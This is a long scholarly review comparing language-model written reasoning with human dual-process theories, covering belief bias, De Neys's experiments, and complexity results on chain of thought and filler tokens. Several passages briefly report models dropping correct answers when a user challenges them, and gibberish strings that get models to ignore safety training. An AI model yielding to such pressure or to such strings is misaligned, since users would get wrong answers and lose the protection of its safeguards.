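Højer makes the fullest case that the process is the same throughout. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each possible context:

κ_θ(· | x) = p_θ(next token | x), where x is at most the last L tokens

L is the length of the context window. Generation moves from one context to the next by this rule, and no special rule takes over when the text turns reflective. What looks like logic is a regularity in the rule. If t(x) changes the wording of x but not its logic, a good reasoner should respond to both in nearly the same way:

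distance between κ_θ(· | x) and κ_θ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Training rewards a model for matching its data and does nothing to enforce this condition, and Højer cites several studies in which irrelevant changes to a problem altered models' answers. He would drop the word "reasoning" and speak of "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction.

The Markov description applies to too many systems to distinguish those that reason from those that don't. Every program on an ordinary computer, including one that proves theorems, also moves from state to state by a fixed rule. A transformer's rule can be extremely complicated, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 allow about 10^4,699 possible contexts.

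People also fail the invariance test. In the belief-bias experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, a believable conclusion raised acceptance of invalid arguments by 61 percentage points. For a yes-or-no response, Højer's distance measure equals this difference, so ε is at least 0.61 if we treat the group as a single reasoner. Psychologists still credited people with the ability to reason and concluded that belief interferes with it.

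A more basic objection is that a shared substrate does not rule out distinct modes. A computer's processor repeats the same cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions whether it is running a calculator or a chess program. The programs differ in what the memory holds. A model's context plays a similar role because, as Levy and colleagues point out, the next pass has only the text so far to work from. The network may do quite different work after a text that has just set up an equation than after one that ends "The ball costs". The woman at the whiteboard likewise begins every round in the same state, yet she could spend one round guessing and another checking the guess.

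This comparison establishes only a possibility, because a processor can also run one program for longer, and written reasoning might be like that. Written reasoning does change what a model can do. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that when open reasoning models had their reasoning erased, their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result is compatible with the same-process view. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) holds that models "only perform next-token prediction". On its account, each small step makes the correct answer more probable, whether or not people do anything similar.

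### No authority over earlier tokens

A transformer can only add to its text. After it writes "Wait, that can't be right", its earlier answer of "10 cents" is still there, and every later pass can attend to it. No built-in mechanism deletes the answer or gives either it or the correction priority. Training determines how much weight a later pass gives to each, and it could teach a model to favor corrections.

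Several writers nevertheless treat the lack of authority as settled, and they mean different things by it:

- *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) makes a factual claim, that generation "monitors no internal epistemic distinctions at all", and proposes adding a regulator to do it. But it also lists internal signs that may go with an impending error, such as disagreement between repeated samples. The information may be there, then, and the open question is whether the model uses it.
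- *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that models can match human judgments through a mechanism that is "not itself a form of judgment". Metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, is one of seven respects in which it contrasts people with models.
- *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) denies that models have reflective knowledge, which it treats as the basis on which reflective agents revise the justification of their beliefs. It adds that even a full explanation of how a model reaches its decisions would not give the model reflective justification. This is a view about what justification is, so no discovery about a network's internal workings could easily overturn it.

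All three suppose that a real deliberator can assess its own conclusions. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, asks how much power that assessment should have. Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. Agolli uses an invented example to show that the obvious remedy, a veto that makes an agent drop any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, can make a good reasoner worse.

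Suppose a generally reliable critic has warned against 1,000 conclusions, 100 reached by sound reasoning and 900 by defective reasoning. The agent keeps a conclusion only when a certain internal signal is present, which happens in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If each sound conclusion kept counts +1 and each defective one kept counts −1, the agent scores 95 − 45 = 50, while obeying every warning would score 0.

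Suppose the agent also has a self-assessment that cannot detect the signal but has a separate check of its own, and that is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, the self-assessment approves 39, of which 38 are sound, and rejects 101, of which 57 are sound. If it had a veto, the agent would keep only the 39, and its score would fall to 38 − 1 = 37. Although the self-assessment is right 92 percent of the time, it is wrong in most of the cases where the veto would take effect, because there another source of information conflicts with it. Agolli would still use its rejections to decide which conclusions to check before reporting them.

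Agolli does not claim that any existing model works like this, but the example undermines the idea that a deliberative faculty must be able to overrule everything else. On Agolli's account, a self-assessment gains that power through its track record in the disputed cases, which building in the power would not provide. People have no such built-in power either. Evans and Stanovich say only that Type 2 processing *may* replace a first answer, and philosophers have long discussed akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, in people.

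Later tokens often overturn earlier ones. Agolli cites experiments in which models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Other models gave up correct answers when a user challenged them. These models could overrule their earlier answers, but they did so unreliably.

### The objection to the word "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that researchers should stop describing written reasoning as thought, and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They consider it indisputable that these tokens help, but argue against the belief that a reader can learn from them how the model reached its answer.

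The best-known example from Kambhampati and colleagues is the "aha moment", a passage highlighted in DeepSeek's report on R1 in which the model wrote "aha" as if it had suddenly realized something. They write that a person's "aha" can mark a sudden change in her internal state, but a model has no such state to change, and its next forward pass differs from the one before only by the added token.

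This is correct about what follows the word, but it leaves out what came before. An earlier pass gave "aha" some probability, perhaps because the network had registered a contradiction in its text, or perhaps because people often write "aha" at such points. Only evidence from inside the network could distinguish these explanations. Sampling, however, favours Kambhampati and colleagues. A person says "aha" after having a realization, but a model may produce the word first. Because tokens are chosen partly at random, "aha" can appear even when the network gave it little probability, and the text will then probably continue as though a discovery had occurred.

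They also point to how developers train reasoning models. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so nothing requires the intermediate text to mean what it appears to mean. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on search records from the wrong mazes still solved mazes well. R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the model became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it to make the text more readable. Readable reasoning can also mislead people. In a study by members of the same group, people trusted a model's answer more when they saw its reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answer was right.

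In place of thinking, they tentatively suggest that intermediate tokens are additions to the prompt that the model has learned to supply for itself. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

Text that means nothing to people can have large effects on a model. For example, strings of apparent gibberish can get models to ignore their safety training.

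Kambhampati and colleagues say that their main argument is not about whether models reason as people do, and they allow that intermediate text may sometimes mean what it seems to, if only by coincidence. The program that adds 10 to the Catalan numbers would fail their test because a reader would misunderstand its notes, yet it computes the numbers correctly from those notes. A model could likewise deliberate in a code that nobody else can read. This would differ considerably from deliberation as Frankish describes it, in which people can report how they deliberated because they remember the words they used.

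### "Just a next-token predictor"

In casual debate, people often reduce the case to the remark that a language model is "just a next-token predictor". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, answer that one could equally call people "just next-child producers". Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success and produced creatures that prove theorems, so a simple objective can have a complicated result. Predicting what people write may even require modeling their aims in writing it.

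Hussain and colleagues add that the remark is often out of date, because developers now also train models on human feedback and on whether their answers are correct. They ask critics to apply the same standard to models and people. Under some prominent theories, the brain also has a simple predictive objective, yet hardly anyone concludes from those theories that people cannot think.

This refutes the slogan but not the same-weights argument, which is about what a model does when it runs, whatever its developers trained it for. A model trained to give correct answers still produces them one token at a time from one set of weights. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge more substantial objections to machine cognition but do not address them, and they do not argue that models think.

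Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, distinguish reasoning models from early language models. They think the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, suited the early models but does not suit reasoning models, because a parrot learns nothing from what it has just said, while a reasoning model builds on its own text, tries out approaches and corrects mistakes. Kempt and Lavie count this as a form of reasoning, though a brittle one, since the model lacks common sense and experience of the world. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more cautiously describes the process as "at least analogous" to a person's thinking out loud.

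Kempt and Lavie's argument depends on models really correcting their mistakes, but Kambhampati and colleagues would say that text resembling self-correction cannot show that they do.

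## The case that the human theory is too disputed to carry over

People who say that a transformer thinks slowly and people who deny it are both comparing it with humans, whose thinking they assume comes in two kinds. Many psychologists doubt that assumption, and some would abandon the distinction altogether. Wim De Neys keeps it but argues that other psychologists have been wrong about which answers intuition can produce and how people know when to stop and think. If the critics are right, a model's failure to match the theory means little, because people may not match it either.

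### Features that fail to cluster

Textbook tables list the features of the two types in opposite columns. Such a table is informative only if the features in each column occur together, so that knowing a process is unconscious gives reason to expect it to be associative too. In "Two Is Not Always Better Than One" (2009), Keren and Schul questioned both the coherence of such theories and the evidence for two systems. In "The Mythical Number Two" (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh called the division a myth, objecting to the idea that intention, control, awareness and effort vary together.

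Everyday exceptions are easy to find. A practised typist intends to write a particular word, but she types it quickly and without attending to the keys. A name that someone has given up trying to remember may come back an hour later, after a slow process that nobody was directing.

*The Unity of Higher Cognition* (Sorensen, 2016) collects experimental examples of what the philosopher Richard Samuels calls "crossover". People judge the size of an Arabic numeral in about a fifth of a second, even when doing so interferes with another task. That looks like Type 1 processing, but the tables describe Type 1 processes as evolutionarily old, and Arabic numerals are a recent invention. Sorensen also cites studies suggesting that unconscious racial attitudes follow rules.

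*Fast logic* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) describes how Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to judge quickly whether a conclusion was believable, ignoring whether it followed from the premises. An example is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers," where the conclusion is true but doesn't follow. People took longer and made more mistakes about believability when logic and belief disagreed, so they were apparently registering the logic without meaning to.

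Sorensen concludes that Type 1 and Type 2 processes are probably not natural kinds, meaning groupings that support many predictions, like the chemical elements and unlike pets. He would keep the labels at most as a source of hypotheses. He also says that some of the correlations the theory gets right are trivial, since an automatic process is fast more or less by definition. But a list of exceptions does not establish how common they are. Sorensen counts a correlation as strong if it holds more than 80 percent of the time, a figure he admits is arbitrary, and a handful of examples is too few to determine whether the features fall short of it.

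Evans and Stanovich accept that the features do not always occur together, because they treat all but a few of them as mere correlates. A fast logical judgment therefore refutes the textbook table of features but not their theory. This reply succeeds, but it makes the theory harder to use. Researchers cannot identify Type 2 processing by its slowness, its logical form or the correctness of its result, so they have to show that it needs working memory.

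### One set of rules

In 2011 Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so psychologists don't need two kinds of process to explain them. A problem from De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) can illustrate the idea. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one red, and a large tray holds 100, nine red. You win a prize for drawing a red marble. The small tray gives a 10 percent chance and the large one 9 percent, but people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles.

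A dual-process theorist would say that an association draws people to the large tray and that only reasoning by rule leads them to the small one. On the single-process view, people who choose the large tray are also following a rule, which is to choose the tray with more red marbles. This rule is cruder than comparing proportions, but it works well when both trays have the same number of white marbles. The two rules differ in how much effort they take. As Sorensen describes this theory, known as the unimodel, processes lie on a continuum, so some can have features from both columns. He would prefer it to dual-process theory if it can explain as much, because it is simpler.

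A single process can also explain some of the evidence for two processes, such as the effect of a memory load on belief bias. If checking whether a conclusion is believable takes less effort than checking whether it follows from the premises, people under a memory load will rely more on believability, even if both checks use the same process.

The proposal is weak because it uses the word "rule" too loosely. In that loose sense, almost any regular behaviour follows a rule, including a thermostat's. Dual-process theorists mean something narrower, such as a procedure that a person holds in mind and applies step by step. Describing both kinds of judgment in terms of rules does not show that the brain produces them in the same way.

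### Right answers at the first attempt

De Neys criticizes the assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that some answers can come only from deliberation. On this assumption, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem typically think of 10 cents first and then correct themselves. Theorists of moral judgment make the same assumption when they say that deciding to sacrifice one person to save five takes deliberation because the intuitive response is to do no harm. Theorists of cooperation disagree about whether people are intuitively generous or selfish, but each camp assigns one choice to intuition and the other to deliberation.

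Exclusivity concerns only problems in which a tempting answer competes with a reasoned one, and psychologists had some evidence for it in those cases. People who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and score higher on ability tests, and that answer often becomes less common under time pressure.

Limiting people's deliberation has only small effects on their choices and accuracy. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) restricted people's ability to deliberate on a wide range of classic problems. Accuracy fell only from 62 to 52 percent. If right answers depended on deliberation, and the restrictions prevented it, accuracy should have fallen much further. In studies of cooperation, limiting deliberation increased generous choices by an average of 3.1 percent.

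A slow right answer also doesn't show that a wrong one came before it. Someone solving the bat-and-ball problem might set up the equation immediately and never consider 10 cents. Frederick found crossed-out answers that suggest some people did consider it first, but Bago and De Neys point out that he did not say how many.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues devised a more direct test, the two-response experiment. People are told to give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. The test's weakness is that some people may deliberate before the first answer anyway. Bago and De Neys tried to prevent this in four experiments. In the first, 101 people were only told to answer at once. The second added a deadline, the third added a demanding task to do at the same time, and the fourth added both.

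To choose the deadline, Bago and De Neys had 52 other people read the problems and click on an answer at random. Reading and clicking took 2.92 seconds on average for one kind of problem and 2.62 seconds for the other, so they set the deadline at 3 seconds. Earlier researchers had used longer texts and needed to allow 12 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to think.

In eight problems, each person judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, as in the argument about roses. In eight others, they learned that a group contained, for example, 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that a person from it was strong. They then had to say whether this person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The description suggests a boxer, but engineers outnumber boxers by 199 to 1, so "strong" would have to fit boxers 199 times as often as engineers just to make the chances equal. The tempting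 answer was wrong in half of the problems and correct in the other half.

If exclusivity holds, people who finish with the right answer to a conflicting problem should usually start with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys frequently found that they had started with the right one. The results hardly varied across the four experiments, although hidden deliberation should have become rarer as the restrictions tightened. De Neys reports the same pattern in later studies, including some with the bat-and-ball problem. He concludes that people do sometimes correct a wrong first answer by deliberating, but rarely, and that the supposedly deliberate answer is more often there from the start. (This concerns the people who end up right. Plenty of others give the tempting answer twice.)

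The correct first answers could have been guesses, since each problem in these four experiments offered only two answers and a guess would be right half the time. But people gave those answers quickly and with high confidence, which is unusual for guesses. It is harder to rule out brief deliberation within the 3 seconds, and a defender of exclusivity can always ask for a tighter deadline. De Neys concedes that nobody can rule out such deliberation completely, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much mental load separates intuition from deliberation.

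People who answer wrongly also seem to register the right answer. They tend to be slower and less confident on problems where the tempting answer is wrong than on matched problems where it is correct. De Neys cites studies that found this even under time pressure or cognitive load, though some other studies found no such effect.

A correct intuitive answer may still differ from a correct deliberate one. In another study by Bago and De Neys, people who were right at the first attempt often struggled to explain why, whereas those who were right after reflection usually could. Some researchers suspect that fast "logical" judgments respond to surface features that tend to accompany valid arguments. If so, these judgments would often be right without using logic, but would fail when an argument's surface features didn't match its validity.

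### How anyone knows when to deliberate

De Neys also criticizes how dual-process theories explain the switch from intuition to deliberation. He considers five explanations and finds that none works if intuition cannot produce the right answer.

- Deliberation watches over intuition and steps in when they conflict. But to discover that 10 cents conflicts with 5 cents, a person must already have worked out 5 cents, which means deliberating before there was any reason to.
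- A low-effort form of deliberation does the watching. If low effort is enough to reach 5 cents, the answer doesn't require hard thought after all. If it isn't, there is still nothing to compare 10 cents with.
- A third system compares the results of intuition and deliberation. It too has to wait for a result from deliberation.
- Both processes always run side by side, as Sloman proposed, so people need no switch. They would then spend effort on every trivial question. They would also have to wait for the slow answer before trusting the fast one, or else trust it without knowing whether the two agree.
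- People never switch by themselves, and deliberate only when nothing comes to mind or someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it leaves out everyone who catches the mistake unprompted.

The argument assumes that a switch has to detect a conflict between two particular answers, but a weak feeling of rightness, in Thompson's sense, could trigger deliberation without one. If 10 cents came to mind with little confidence in the bat-and-ball problem, the low confidence could start deliberation before the person had thought of 5 cents. De Neys's own model allows for this, because it lets a single weak intuition trigger deliberation. So a theorist can keep exclusivity and still have a switch, although the switch will fail when a wrong answer feels right, as 10 cents is meant to.

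### Competing intuitions

De Neys's model starts with intuitions of different strengths. In the simplest case there are two, with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1. The strength of an intuition depends on how firmly experience has tied it to some feature of the problem, and it can rise and fall within seconds. Intuitive processing continuously compares the two strengths, which gives a level of uncertainty

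U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation starts when U passes a threshold d. It can suppress an intuition, work through a procedure such as algebra, or look for a justification, and anything it does changes the strengths. Deliberation stops when U falls below d again.

Suppose d is 0.7, and three people are solving the bat-and-ball problem (the numbers are invented):

| | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | Result |
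|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Answers 10 cents at once |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Answers 5 cents at once |
| Cara | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Deliberates |

Ann and Ben are equally certain, and neither deliberates. Cara checks 10 cents and finds that it makes the total $1.20. As her intuition for 10 cents weakens from 0.8 to 0.6, her uncertainty rises to 1, so thinking makes her less sure at first. Once the intuition drops to 0.1, her uncertainty falls to 0.5 and she answers 5 cents. If she had instead looked for reasons to believe her first answer, she might have strengthened that intuition and stopped there.

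Leibo and colleagues propose that people feel conflict when two continuations are about equally likely, which is similar to De Neys's account. De Neys says his argument does not depend on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree. Someone who thinks they differ only in degree still has to explain what makes a person deliberate more.

De Neys calls the model a first sketch. One problem with its formula is that two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. He suggests multiplying by the strengths, so that U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂. But when nothing comes to mind, both strengths are zero and so is U, which means a person facing an entirely unfamiliar question would never start to think. The original formula correctly gives U = 1 in that case.

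It is also unclear where the correct intuition comes from. De Neys attributes it to practice. Adults learned about fractions at school, so comparing proportions may have become automatic. He admits there is little direct evidence for this. His explanation seems plausible for the marble problem but less so for a bat-and-ball problem with new prices, where the answer has to be calculated. Commentators on his paper suggest that intuition may supply only a suspicion that the first answer is wrong, or a sense that algebra would be safer. They add that hard-to-read type or an instruction to think carefully can also make people deliberate, though neither obviously strengthens a rival answer.

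### What defenders of exclusivity keep

Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, distinguishes producing an answer from selecting it. Intuition might produce both 10 cents and 5 cents, while only deliberation selects 5 cents. This is compatible with De Neys's switch, because intuition still produces two answers to compare. It fits less well with the two-response experiments, in which people selected the right answer before they had time to deliberate.

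Dewey accepts that evidence and proposes a weaker claim, that intuition is more likely to select some answers and deliberation others. Researchers need at least this much to compare the two. When Joshua Greene and colleagues looked for the brain activity behind moral intuition in 2001, they first had to decide which judgments were intuitive. Dewey thinks they classified the judgments wrongly but sees no way to avoid classifying them. One suggestion is to classify responses by their conditions, treating them as more likely to be intuitive when something makes the correct answer less noticeable. The weaker claim is easier to defend than strict exclusivity, but it lets researchers infer much less from an individual answer about how someone reached it.

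Research on mindreading, the ability to track what other people believe, offers stronger support. Cognition and Culture's *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading* describes a theory by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill. In their theory, a fast, inflexible system explains why even infants seem to track false beliefs, and a slower, flexible one explains why most children cannot answer questions about them until they are about four and a half. In a 1994 study by Clements and Perner, three-year-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search, but said the person would go somewhere else.

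A difference between looking and speaking could have many causes, so these researchers search for what they call a signature limit, an error that only one of the processes under consideration would make. Low and Watts reported one in 2013. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults all looked to the correct place when a person was wrong about where an object was, but to the wrong place when the person was wrong about what the object was. Their spoken answers improved with age, as usual. If adults look to the wrong place but answer correctly when they have time to think, the fast process seems unable to reach some conclusions that the slow one can.

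De Neys can reply that practice turns slow conclusions into fast ones. That shows only that some fast process could come to produce the conclusion, and the process guiding these eye movements apparently has not, even in adults. Another finding is a problem for his idea that uncertainty triggers the switch to deliberation. In a 2001 experiment by Ruffman and colleagues, children bet on which of two slides a boy with a false belief would come down. The younger ones bet everything on the wrong slide while looking at the correct one. If deliberation produced the bets, it began without any sign of uncertainty. Not everyone agrees that looking and betting reflect separate processes, and this evidence concerns predicting behaviour, not solving puzzles. Still, it shows that exclusivity may hold for some abilities and fail for others.

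### If people have no sharp division either

The clustering critique implies that researchers should test a language model for each feature of the two systems separately, because finding one would give no reason to expect the others. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on De Neys, holds that researchers must test how far a process has the features of each system. In a model, they could test whether written reasoning starts without an instruction, whether it depends on what is in the context, and whether it follows a rule when the content is misleading.

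If Kruglanski and Gigerenzer are right, people have no separate deliberative faculty, so lacking one does not set transformers apart. The argument that dual-process accounts don't apply to transformers because the same weights produce both fast and deliberative answers is then much weaker. A model's effort setting is also easier to compare with human thinking, which would vary by degree too. But a person's effort and a model's token count could both vary by degree and still have little in common.

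De Neys found that people who reason their way to the correct answer often gave it before deliberating. If a model's direct answer to the bat-and-ball problem is correct and its written reasoning reaches the same answer, this is therefore no sign of hidden deliberation or that the written reasoning is a sham. Comparing the two answers amounts to a two-response experiment with better controls. A researcher can make sure that a model writes nothing before its first answer, whereas psychologists can only hope that a deadline has stopped people from deliberating. The researcher still can't rule out that the model's layers do something resembling reasoning. The probabilities of "5" and "10" give a rough measure of the strength of each answer, but they don't show whether anything in the model responds when the two are close.

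If the mindreading researchers are right, some human abilities are sharply divided between two processes, and the way to test for such a division in a model is to look for a signature limit. A signature limit here would be a mistake that persists in direct answers even after training has made the right answer familiar, but does not appear when the model reasons in writing. A higher score with written reasoning would not be enough to show a division, since a single process given more time could also produce it.

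## Whether written reasoning is a different kind of computation or only more of it

Extra tokens could help a transformer by letting it do more work in parallel, or by letting it work in sequence, with each step starting from the result of the one before. More parallel work would only be more of the same computation, while sequential work could be a different kind. The comparison with a notepad depends on sequential work, since people use notepads to carry results from one step to the next. Theorists have proved a good deal about what sequential steps add, and experimenters have tried to separate their effect from that of parallel work by giving models meaningless dots in place of written steps.

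### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

Within a forward pass, each layer computes the vectors for all positions at once, using only the vectors from the layer below. A longer question therefore increases the computation in each layer but adds no layers. In a 60-layer model, a chain of results that each depend on the one before can run through at most 60 layers, whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand.

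The stored vectors for earlier tokens don't remove this limit. If the network computes an intermediate result at layer 50 of some position, later positions can attend to it only from layer 51 upwards, which leaves ten layers to use it.

Once a model has written an intermediate result into the text, a new pass can use it from the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as writing a token back, which "resets the 'depth'" of the result to zero. If a 60-layer model writes 199 tokens and then a one-token answer, it makes 200 passes, so the answer can depend on up to 200 × 60 = 12,000 layers in succession.

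### What fits in one pass

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

TC0 is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit, or network of simple gates, can solve. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether most of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, but the longest path from input to output must stay the same length however long the input becomes. The circuit can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Such circuits can still add long lists of numbers, multiply and divide.

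Every problem in TC0 is also in P. Theorists believe that P is much larger, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume "log precision", meaning that the number of bits in each value inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the number of input tokens (log₂ of a million is about 20). With so few bits, one vector cannot hold a long text, so the network must spread the work across positions. If TC0 is smaller than P, a single pass, whatever its weights, cannot solve some problems in P, including systems of linear equations.

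The theorem applies only to exact solutions on long enough inputs, so a real model may still solve short cases. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that the limit comes from the parallelism that makes training efficient. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the network processes all positions at once, and any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

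### How power grows with the number of written steps

The theorem about a single pass does not cover a model that reads its own output. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before its answer. Let TIME(t(n)) be the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

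TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

The left side holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine at the rate of one token per step. The right side limits how much more it could do. The square appears because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, which a Turing machine has to imitate one at a time. What the model gains depends on how the number of written tokens grows:

- If it grows as the logarithm of n, with perhaps 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, the model gains little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem where so few steps would help. An argument from Li and colleagues explains why. If each token has two possible values, 10 tokens can turn out in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one.
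- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Trying every possibility no longer works, because 1,000 two-valued tokens can turn out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P. Running a large model for that long would often be impractical.

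The positive results assume an idealized transformer. Its attention averages evenly over the positions with the highest score, no position attends to itself, and the network can normalize selected parts of a vector. Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a fixed number of bits per value and vectors whose length grows as log n. They show that T written tokens are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, computed by using attention to fetch the gate's two inputs and the feed-forward part to combine them. However, their theorem allows a different network for each input length.

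A further theorem, by Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, concerns models that already write at length. For any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

Some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 written tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. No length is enough for every problem, and the proof does not rely on the unproved belief that TC0 is smaller than P.

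Together, these results suggest that written reasoning is both a different kind of computation and more of it. With enough written steps, a model can very probably solve problems that no model of any size can solve by answering directly in a single pass. But writing 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 is only more of the same kind of computation, and so is raising an effort setting from medium to high.

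### Five objects and a list of swaps

Put five objects, A to E, in positions 1 to 5, and swap the contents of two positions at a time.

| Positions swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |
| 2 and 3 | D A E B C |

A ends in position 2. A model that writes out the right-hand column needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each new row. For a thousand swaps the model has to write a thousand rows, but the last row is no harder to produce than the first because each step uses the same two inputs.

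To answer directly, the model has to output the token for 2 after one pass. If there are more swaps than layers, it can't follow them one by one, but it could combine neighbouring swaps. The first two together move the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 2 to 1, and the one in 5 to 2. While some positions in the network compute this, others can combine the third and fourth swaps, and the next layers can combine the results. Five swaps then take three rounds instead of five, and 1,000 swaps take ten.

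Ten rounds may well fit into 60 layers, so the theorems don't rule out a large model answering directly. They concern growing lists, for which the number of rounds rises slowly but without limit. For five objects, a method with a fixed number of rounds would disprove a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. Mathematicians know such a method for four or fewer objects.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a version of this problem in which each step could rearrange all five objects. Without written steps, the models were right about 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing among five options. Models that learned to write the intermediate arrangements solved the problem well, even with few layers.

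Written steps also give a model more to learn from, since every intermediate arrangement is an extra correct answer to train on. To check whether this explained the difference, the researchers trained other models to predict the same arrangements at positions within the question, without writing them down and reading them back. Those models still failed on the five-object problem. Shallow models trained this way did well on a task that suits parallel work, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, for lists of moderate length. So the models needed to read their results back on the serial problem, as the theory predicts.

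The experiment is good evidence that the text can carry results between steps. But the training data contained the correct steps, and the researchers scored the models on how well they continued a correct chain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text would learn the procedure.

### Sequence without deliberation

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such results to trained models as "a central challenge".

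Even if a trained model uses its text to work in sequence, it may not be deliberating. Working in sequence is only a correlate of Type 2 processing, and a few lines of ordinary code can carry out a million swaps, each starting from the result of the last, without deliberating.

Tasks that people deliberate over may not need a long sequence of steps, either. Multiplication is in TC0, so a single pass could in principle work out 17 × 24, which people do in stages. The bat-and-ball problem takes three lines of algebra, far fewer steps than a large model has layers. If a model answers 10 cents directly and 5 cents after writing out its reasoning, the theorems don't explain the difference, which must come from what the model has learned.

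In *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) uses complexity theory to support a mapping like that of Booch and colleagues, with neural networks as System 1 and symbolic programs as System 2. The limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass fit this mapping. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps fits it less well, because it can in principle solve every problem that a symbolic program can solve in polynomial time.

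### Dots in place of words

If a model writes "2x = 0.10" before its answer, it gains both the information in those symbols and several extra positions at which to compute. Experimenters can remove the information and keep the positions by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots.

Each filler dot has its own vector at every layer, which can gather information from the question and which the answer position can attend to. The dots are all the same and known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. Filler therefore allows more computation without adding sequential steps. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC0, because the circuit's size is still polynomial in the original input length.

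Early tests found no benefit at all. On standard question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers. Pfau and colleagues suspected that the models lacked suitable training and the benchmarks lacked suitable problems. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit, ignoring carries. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains such a triple:

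Adding the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 gives 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, and adding the second digits gives 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. Dropping the tens from each sum leaves 00.

Twelve items form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. A model can use each dot to add one pair, then check in the next layer whether a third item brings the sum to zero. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots but failed on the longer lists without them, even after five times as much training.

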